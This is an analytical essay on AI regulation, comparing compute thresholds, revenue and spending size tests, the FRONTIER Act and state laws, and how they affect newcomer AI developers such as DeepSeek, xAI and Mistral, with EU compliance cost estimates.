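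One provision could affect start-ups that the framework does not cover. Anthropic wants official channels for covered developers to report "distillation attacks" (unauthorised attempts to train a model on their models' outputs) to the government and to one another. Training on a leading model's outputs is one of the cheapest ways for a start-up to build a competitive product. If incumbents shared what they knew, a start-up caught doing this without permission could lose access to all their models at once. The proposal concerns only unauthorised distillation, so a start-up could still distil open-weight models whose licences allow it.

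*Proposed Principles for AI Legislation* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, followed a September essay that asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival labs could coordinate on safety. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that much of what Amodei wanted in September was already binding in the EU. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) linked the timing of the November essay to the Democrats' takeover of both houses of Congress in January. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

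### Sacks's objection and the size test

Sacks had already attacked the 10²⁵ line in October, when he responded to a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

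EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported Sacks's fuller argument of November 30. He argued that leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, so the proposed threshold is about 100 times too low to single them out. He added that it would also cover developers of less capable systems, and that well-funded laboratories could afford the compliance costs more easily than these developers.

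If the duties cost $10 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would add 0.7% to the cost of a training run of 10^27 operations, which is about $1.4 billion at $2 per H100-hour. For a start-up whose only model took 10^25 operations, they would add 71% to a compute bill of $14 million. Many developers would then choose to stay below the threshold, and Sacks would be right that the rule favoured incumbents.

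The size test changes this calculation because the start-up with the $14 million model would almost certainly be exempt. For a company that only just met the revenue condition, the same duties would cost $10 million, or 2% of its AI revenue. For one that only just met the spending condition, they would add 1% to its research budget. Larger companies would still have an advantage, since $10 million is only 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but the handicap is small for a company already earning $500 million.

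Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the October draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. Sacks's word "eventually" suggests that he did not expect the draft to cover most start-ups immediately. His argument is therefore partly a prediction that companies will grow large enough to meet the size test, which could happen in two ways.

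A start-up could meet the threshold through spending. Fernandez said it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", but WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital. Fernandez is probably right about revenue and WIRED about research budgets. A start-up that spends $250 million this year and doubles its budget annually reaches $1 billion in two years, perhaps before it has sold much. The framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation but mentions no such adjustment for the spending figure.

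The other is through loose definitions. The framework applies to companies that "develop AI models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP", but it does not say whether fine-tuning someone else's model counts as developing it, and it does not define "AI-derived revenue". On a broad reading, it would cover a software company that earns $600 million a year from a coding assistant and has spent $200,000 adapting an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. Under California's wording, which counts only the compute that the developer itself used, the same company would fall far below the threshold. One sentence in a bill could settle whether fine-tuning counts, and it would probably help application companies more than raising the threshold to 10^26.

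Even on the broad reading, "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. Few companies there earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion a year researching it.

### What McCandlish disclosed about Claude

A few days after Sacks's November remarks, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish added that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than its peers.

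The statement seems to conflict with Sacks's figure. If a typical Claude model took 8 × 10^25 operations, the proposed threshold would be an eighth of that, not a hundredth.

But both statements can be true. Sacks was talking about the leading models, and McCandlish about most releases, which include smaller and cheaper versions. A company that released eight models below 10^26 and two at 10^27 would fit both descriptions. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its strongest models are among the exceptions.

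McCandlish also did not explain how Anthropic counts training compute, which could change the answer. A figure for pre-training alone would leave out the reinforcement learning that California's law includes. Similarly, if Anthropic trained an unreleased model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distilled it into a released model using 5 × 10^25, the released model would count as small unless the total included the larger model's training.

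If Anthropic counts training compute roughly as California does, most of its 2026 releases did not require a transparency report under SB 53, although the company is a large frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the 10^26 threshold. A threshold of 10^25 would cover those releases but change nothing for a rival whose models all exceed 10^26. This is presumably why McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more, but Anthropic does not know its rivals' compute totals either, so the most it can claim is that this is probably true.

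The disclosure supports both sides of the dispute over entry. It weakens the idea that a lower threshold would affect only small companies, since Anthropic, one of the largest developers, has many models between 10^25 and 10^26. But it also suggests that a company can sell competitive models without passing 10^26, so the present threshold leaves newcomers more room to compete than Sacks's figure of 10^27 implies. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 without a size test would remove most of that room. With the size test, most newcomers would keep their exemption, while Anthropic would lose it for its models in that range.

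### The argument between Achiam and Shavit

Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's mission-alignment team, argued against compute thresholds altogether in June 2026, the month Anthropic published its framework. Yo Shavit, who has worked on safety policy at OpenAI, defended them as protection for smaller models. Without a compute threshold, a law needs another way to define which models it covers. If the definition is based on what a model can do, even the developer of a small model may have to run tests to show that it is exempt. With a threshold, that developer only has to calculate the model's training compute, which takes a multiplication.

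A threshold of 10^25 protects developers less than one of 10^26, since they can use only a tenth as much compute before they have to consider the law. In Anthropic's proposal, the size test therefore provides most of the protection for newcomers, and the compute threshold mainly exempts large companies whose models are small. Shavit's defence also gets weaker if small models become dangerous. Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and says a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Such a threshold would bring back the uncertainty that a compute threshold avoids.

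### Who would be newly covered

Without a size test, the lower threshold would newly cover every developer whose largest model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train. These could include a start-up that had raised $50 million, a foreign laboratory that sells in the United States, or a large company with a modest AI project. Based on the projections in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, moving the threshold would add 84 models by the end of 2028, roughly doubling the number covered. The number of developers would grow by less because, as McCandlish's statement implies, some of the 84 would come from companies already covered.

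A $500 million revenue test would remove most of the start-ups from this group and leave two kinds of addition:

- **More models at companies already covered.** Anthropic says it is one of these. The extra cost per model would be modest, because the company already has the staff and a safety framework.
- **Large companies that have never passed 10^26.** In 2024 Meta was in this position if its largest Llama 3 model was the biggest it had trained.

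If lawmakers lowered the threshold in a law structured like SB 53, start-ups that train models with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would take on the basic duties, such as publishing a transparency report, which would probably cost them less than 0.1% of what they spend on a training run. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue would not take on the heavier duties, however much compute they used.

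California counts all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, while Anthropic's proposal would count only revenue from AI. Consider a telecoms group with $30 billion in sales, $100 million of it from AI, and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. It would be covered if all its revenue counted, but if only AI revenue counted, it would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's proposal would therefore exempt more established companies entering from other industries. Its spending condition would also cover a few start-ups that have little revenue but research budgets above $1 billion.

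### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the threshold at 10^26. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It sorts developers above the threshold into three tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The table compares the bill with the state laws and Anthropic's framework.

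| | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Size test for heavier duties | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, per year |
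| Top tier | None | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | None |
| Above the compute threshold, below the size test | Basic duties | Transparency reports and incident reports | No duties |
| Outside checks | Annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | Annual audit, plus ongoing review by a licensed verifier in the top tier | Regular independent evaluation |

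The FRONTIER Act would give some newcomers heavier duties than Anthropic's framework would, even though the bill's compute threshold is higher. A start-up could meet the bill's spending condition with an average of $333 million a year and its revenue condition with less than $17 million a year. A start-up that had trained one model above 10^26, spent $400 million a year on AI and earned $30 million a year would be a large frontier developer under the bill after three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and pay an auditor. California would give the same company only basic duties, and Anthropic's framework would exempt it.

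On the other hand, a developer must meet both a revenue and a spending condition to leave the lowest tier, which protects a start-up that has nothing to sell yet. The start-up that spends $800 million a year would meet the spending condition in 15 months but stay in the lowest tier until it had earned $50 million. Almost no newcomer would fall into the top tier, which has the most demanding requirement: a licensed organisation must continually assess whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

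The proposal would be stricter than California's law for developers in the lowest tier. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer's transparency report would have to cover risk assessments, which California requires only of large developers. The penalty for breaking the transparency rules would be up to $1 million per violation per day, and the summary does not limit it to large companies. A start-up that published a required report 30 days late could in theory owe $30 million.

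The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. A newcomer below the thresholds would therefore face no new duties unless Congress passed another law. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and consider falling computing costs, better algorithms and how a change would affect the companies the bill regulates. But if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, Commerce could not lower the compute threshold in response.

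The proposal would also give the government a published procedure for stopping a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days at a time on a full finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Start-ups would at least know these rules in advance, whereas the current framework is secret.

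### Whether a federal law would override the states

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so claims like California's nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue. In the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, praised the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The saving for start-ups would be modest because the three state laws are already so similar.

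In June, Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier version as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no end date for its preemption of state laws.

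Anthropic's position has been less consistent. In June it urged Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). Its framework would limit any override of state laws to the functions that Congress chose to take over. But the October draft, which Politico published after a leak, would have overridden the three state laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the company wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut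 down its models.

For start-ups above 10^26, whether Congress overrides the state laws matters more than the new compute threshold. If Congress adopted Anthropic's coverage rule and overrode those laws, a start-up with a $280 million model and no revenue would no longer have the basic duties it has today, while incumbents would face stricter rules. If the state laws remained in force, the start-up's duties would not change.

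Hashim reported that the October draft also let evaluators certify themselves, with no licence or official standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. This would make compliance cheaper for a newcomer large enough to be covered, and make the audits less informative. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would probably charge more, but only companies in its top tier would have to hire them.

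### Prospects in Congress

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Another House bill, introduced on June 25, would require frontier model developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

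In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were preparing a bill that sources described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Any bill not passed by the time the present Congress ends on January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities could then choose a different compute threshold or size test, or decide not to override state laws, though Stanton expects a potentially cool response from the White House.

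## Newcomers on both sides of the lines

Young companies are already above and below the existing compute thresholds. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps the most detailed public list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The list ends in mid-2025 and contains 33 models from 12 developers. Two of the models, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26.

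| Developer | Founded | Models above 10^25 | Largest numerical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | 1998 | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | 2023 | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | 2004 | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | 2019 | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | 2023 | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | 2022 | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | 2012 | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
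| Nvidia | 1993 | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | 1933 | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | 1987 | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Three of the twelve, xAI, Mistral and Inflection, were founded in 2022 or later, so the EU threshold covers newcomers too. Inflection soon stopped competing because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, more than a year before the EU duties began.

The count is uncertain because most developers don't disclose how much compute they use for training. When they publish enough detail, Epoch calculates compute from the model's parameters and training tokens, or from the chips used and the training time. Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For many of the others, it infers compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known.

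When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU line. Eight models on the list have no numerical estimate. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below the line but cannot rule out, so the true count could be as high as 55.

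The count above 10^26 operations is even less certain. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and that figure looks high given Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has since clarified that its own figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The largest training run Epoch knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Sacks may be right that leading models now take 10^27, but no public record shows a training run that large.

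### Forecasts, and a line that moves with the leaders

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Both are 90% intervals. The forecast has four steps:

1. Total computing for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year.
2. Developers use 40% of it to train models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
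3. Models of different sizes share this compute as they did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90%.
4. A simulation draws models of each size until the compute runs out.

The result depends heavily on how much of a year's training compute goes into the largest run. If the share is 50%, at most two developers can work at that scale, while a share of 5% leaves room for twenty. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale, and cited xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers already doing so. Their counts are high partly because they assumed that newcomers would keep entering. The counts also include some Chinese models that will never be sold in Europe and so will have no legal duties there.

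Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. The number of publicly known models is far behind that pace. Secrecy explains some of the difference, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that developers have also needed fewer huge runs than the forecasters expected.

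Kumar and Manning also modelled a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, instead of a growing number. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with numerical estimates, only four are clearly above that, and they come from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection would be exempt.

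Such a line would spare challengers, but it would be as hard to plan around as Hooker's moving threshold, because it depends on how much compute a rival has secretly used. One company that trained a model ten times larger than anyone else's would also exempt every other developer, including the other incumbents. A regulator could avoid both problems by publishing a new number at fixed intervals. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of this kind in a study for the European Commission, included in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they also recommended raising the EU line to 10^26.

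### DeepSeek: competing from below

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 in December 2024. It reported that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Training used 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, describes the model as near the state of the art in August 2025. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations, and it estimates that 50 to 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. A threshold low enough to include V3 would therefore cover many other developers.

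DeepSeek has no duties under the American state laws. In the EU it counts as a provider of general-purpose models, but its open licence leaves it with only the copyright policy and the summary of training data. That could change with V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. The company gives it 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens, so pre-training alone took at least

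6 × (49 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24

operations, or 94% of the EU line. For an earlier model, V3.2, DeepSeek reported spending more than 10% as much compute on the later stages of training as on pre-training. The same proportion would take V4-Pro to about 1.03 × 10^25 and into the systemic-risk tier. Because the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, DeepSeek could probably defend a total on either side.

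DeepSeek has said little in public about the AI Act. Its clearest conflict with European regulators has been over privacy. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 after the company argued that European law did not apply to it.

A shortage of chips has held the company back more than rules have. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but that bans on exporting advanced chips to China were. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Smuggling has eased the shortage somewhat for Chinese developers in general. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. In its report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed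 the model's narrower knowledge to having used less training compute than leading rivals, and said it planned to use more.

Open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, have still stayed close to the leaders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. Customers who can accept that lag therefore have alternatives to the incumbents, including some from developers below every threshold.

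### xAI: crossing both lines within two years

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Epoch estimates that training used 3 × 10^25 operations for Grok 2, released in August 2024, and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, released six months later. No other newcomer has crossed both thresholds so quickly.

The company now has the heaviest duties under the compute-based laws. It was in California's heavier tier even before it merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and New York and Illinois will treat it the same way from January. In the EU it has duties for systemic-risk models, but it has until August 2027 to bring Grok 4 into compliance because the model went on sale three weeks before those duties began.

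xAI's public objections have mostly concerned other rules. Besides rejecting two chapters of the EU Code, it sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data however much compute they use.

xAI has enough chips, so its methods and staff are more likely reasons that it lags behind its rivals. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use its Colossus computing clusters, which xAI built. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI had pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that it lacked rivals' algorithmic improvements. By February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left.

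xAI shows that a newcomer can cross the highest threshold, meet the duties and keep competing, at least with Musk's money and contacts.

### Mistral: a European company near the EU line

Epoch estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, which supports Clark's guess that Mistral was among the companies the EU would cover. The estimate is based on the reported cost of training and a cloud provider's prices, so the true figure could easily be below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Epoch puts Mistral Large 2, released that July, at 2.1 × 10^25. Both models were on the market before August 2025, so Mistral has until 2027 to meet any systemic-risk duties for them.

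Mistral Large 3, released as an open-weight model in December 2025, had to comply from the start, but it is unclear which duties apply. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion. Its training would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 41 trillion tokens, but Mistral did not publish the token count at launch. The company said it had used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which would take a little over three months to perform 10^25 operations at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3. The model's open licence would free Mistral from most paperwork if training stayed below the threshold; otherwise, Mistral has the same duties as Google.

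In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause the Act for two years. Mistral signed the full Code of Practice the same month. The duties evidently did not stop it from releasing Large 3, though they may have taken up staff time that a larger company could easily spare.

Computing power is the more obvious limit. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 chips, while xAI used a cluster of 200,000 for Grok 4. At $2 per H100-hour, a training run of Grok 4's size costs about $700 million, or about a third of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025.

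### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines: billions raised, little revenue

Two real companies resemble the hypothetical start-up with $2 billion from investors and no revenue.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. By late 2025 the company had raised $3 billion and had no product. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, California's basic duties would apply, but it would not have to publish a transparency report until it released the model. The EU duties would probably not apply until it offered something in Europe. The company has taken little visible part in the debate over thresholds. In November 2025 Sutskever argued that a lack of new ideas now limits progress more than a lack of computing power does. He added that large rivals have less compute left for research than their budgets suggest, because they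 use so much of their compute to serve customers.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that July in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models, which typically takes far less compute than any of the thresholds. In March 2026 the company agreed with Nvidia to install at least a gigawatt of new chips, starting in 2027. Epoch AI considers a data centre of about that size equivalent to 700,000 H100s. At the efficiency Meta achieved, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about four days.

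Under the state laws, Thinking Machines would then have only the basic duties until its revenue passed $500 million in a calendar year. But it would almost certainly exceed the spending threshold in Anthropic's framework, $1 billion a year on research, if it were paying for a gigawatt of computing. WIRED questioned whether the spending test would spare newcomers of this kind.

Both companies have lost founders to incumbents. Meta hired Daniel Gross from Safe Superintelligence and Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines in 2025, and OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz from Thinking Machines in January 2026. Losing several leading researchers at once would set a young laboratory back more than any compliance duty under the present laws could.

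### Looking for runs that stop just short

If a threshold discourages growth, there should be a gap in model sizes just above it. Epoch's list shows no such gap above 10^25. Six models, from Aramco, Zhipu, Inflection, Mistral and Huawei, are estimated at between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. All six came out before the duties began, so they can't show the rule's effect, but they provide a baseline for measuring it.

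Models below the line are easier to examine when developers publish both active parameters and training tokens, as several Chinese companies do.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
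| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | Over 32 trillion | Over 9.4 × 10^24 |

Four of the five models are below half the threshold, where a developer would have no legal reason to stop training. V4-Pro is the only one close to the threshold, and the only one released since the duties began. DeepSeek trained a much smaller model, V4-Flash, on about the same amount of text, so it does not seem to have stopped V4-Pro's training early. DeepSeek's shortage of chips is a simpler explanation for V4-Pro's size than the threshold, though the company could have chosen that size with the threshold in mind.

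Ordinary efficiency gains can also move a developer from above the threshold to below it. Zhipu's GLM-4 took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch's estimate, while its better successor, GLM-4.5, took 4.4 × 10^24. GLM-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that saves money regardless of regulation. The US government had also restricted Zhipu's access to American technology in January 2025.

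Several comparisons could separate avoidance from efficiency:

- Count models just below and just above 10^25, then do the same around 3 × 10^24, where no law has a line. Efficiency should affect both places alike.
- Compare models sold in the EU with similar ones that are not.
- Look for a flagship trained on less data than its smaller siblings, or a run that ended while the model was still improving quickly.

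The first two need dozens of reliable totals. Errors of a factor of two would hide any cluster, and even estimates with the most confident label in Epoch AI's database may be off by a factor of three.

Anthropic said some of its models that might appear to cluster below the 10^26 threshold used far less compute, and it is asking for a lower threshold that would cover them. If it has trained even one larger model, keeping the others below the 10^26 threshold lets it avoid little more than some transparency reports and risk summaries.

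### How a fixed line ages

A fixed threshold becomes easier to reach as chips improve. Kumar and Manning draw on one forecast that chip efficiency will rise 1.65-fold a year. If chip prices stayed the same, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from $140 million to $31 million in three years, and many more start-ups could afford to cross the threshold.

That has not happened since 2024. Nvidia's B200 cost a reported $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, the work an H100 does in an hour costs about $4.20, roughly twice the price in Clark's calculation. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year, but demand has probably grown faster than supply. For now, larger budgets are bringing more firms over the thresholds, and cheaper computing may bring more over later.

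Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let strong models stay below a threshold. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic attributed much of the recent progress in AI to algorithms and not only to added compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a reply to backslashN, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods developed since then could produce an equally good model with 10^26. If his guesses are right, the compute needed for an equally capable model can fall to the threshold within a year.

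If the largest training run had kept growing fivefold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, it would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The largest known run is less than a tenth of that. Unless developers are hiding much larger runs, newcomers below the thresholds have fallen less far behind than they would have under the earlier trend, which improves their prospects.

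However, incumbents may have the most efficient methods. Transformer reported that the large companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best way to train a model before starting a long run. The EU guidelines leave failed experiments out of the total. An incumbent can therefore use ten small experiments to design an efficient run that stays under a threshold, while a newcomer without those results has to use more compute for the same capability and may cross it. Grok 4 and the smaller models that matched it fit this pattern.

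### Reinforcement learning, distillation and computation at use

Reinforcement learning raises the number of covered models wherever the law counts it, as the EU and California do. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes six more. For V4-Pro, each trillion tokens of this training would add

8 × (49 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 3.9 × 10^23

operations, so about 1.5 trillion tokens would close the gap to the EU line. xAI said it trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. A developer that did the same with a pre-training run of 6 × 10^24 would end up with 1.2 × 10^25, although neither stage alone crosses the line.

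*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses an alternative measure, pre-training loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed basing voluntary limits partly on it. Pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so both newcomers and incumbents could use reinforcement learning to improve their models without getting closer to a loss-based limit.

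Distillation lowers the count, and public lists can miss the larger original model if its developer never releases it. Epoch includes only publicly known models in its projections and treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further.

The thresholds also exclude the computation a model uses when it answers, as Hooker pointed out. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts might need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. A hundredfold reduction is probably an upper limit, and it would apply mainly to problems where a computer can check which attempt is right.

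For a newcomer, this turns part of the cost of training into a cost per customer. Suppose a start-up's model has 37 billion active parameters and writes 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each before choosing the best. That takes 7.4 × 10^15 operations, or about one cent at $2 per H100-hour and the speed Meta reached in training. Generating text is usually less efficient than training, so the real cost would be several times higher, perhaps five cents. A company with a million such requests a month might then pay $50,000, which it could cover from sales, instead of having to raise $140 million before selling anything. At a billion requests a month, the bill would be $50 million, and training a larger model might be cheaper.

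## What compliance costs, and what size thresholds have done in other industries

The cost of complying with the duties above a training-compute threshold determines how much an exemption is worth and how heavy the burden is for a newcomer that crosses the threshold. No developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with the EU's systemic-risk duties or SB 53. The available figures are forecasts, mostly made between 2021 and 2025, and several are for drafts that lawmakers later changed.

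### Estimates for the EU

The most detailed forecast is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published during the final negotiations. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's June 2023 text, the strictest version then under discussion. The table shows the extra cost for a single model, calculated from the forecast's assumptions.

| Cost per model | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
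|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation by five staff | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €981,000 | €1.41 million |

The five staff are two researchers who try to make the model misbehave and three legal and operations officers. They work for four months on the smaller model and a little over five months on the larger one.

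The Future Society calls these costs negligible, at 0.42% of total investment for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and 0.07% for one trained with 10^26. But it counts the full purchase price of the chips toward one model, which brings the investment at 10^25 to €234 million. It did so because cloud companies often lacked big enough clusters, so developers had to buy their own chips. Developers can reuse chips they buy, however, and renting enough H100s for the same run costs about $14 million. The compliance cost of €981,000 (about $1.1 million) is nearly 8% of that rental bill, and the equivalent figure for 10^26 is about 1%. A fair share for the smaller model is between 0.42% and 8%. If the memo's €41 million for a year of staff is added to the rental bill, compliance comes to just under 2% of the total.

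The memo's cost estimate is probably too low for a newcomer. It assumes that every affected company already has a red-teaming operation and counts only the five people it would add. That was reasonable for OpenAI, but a start-up might have to build the whole team. The estimate also leaves out the cost of protecting a model's weights from theft and of tracking incidents for as long as the model is on sale, both of which the final Act requires.

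Other assumptions push the estimate up. The memo uses San Francisco salaries, which it puts at two to three times European ones, and includes the cost of a second external evaluation in case the model fails the first. But its publisher wanted binding duties from 10^24 operations upwards, and so had an interest in showing that these duties were cheap.

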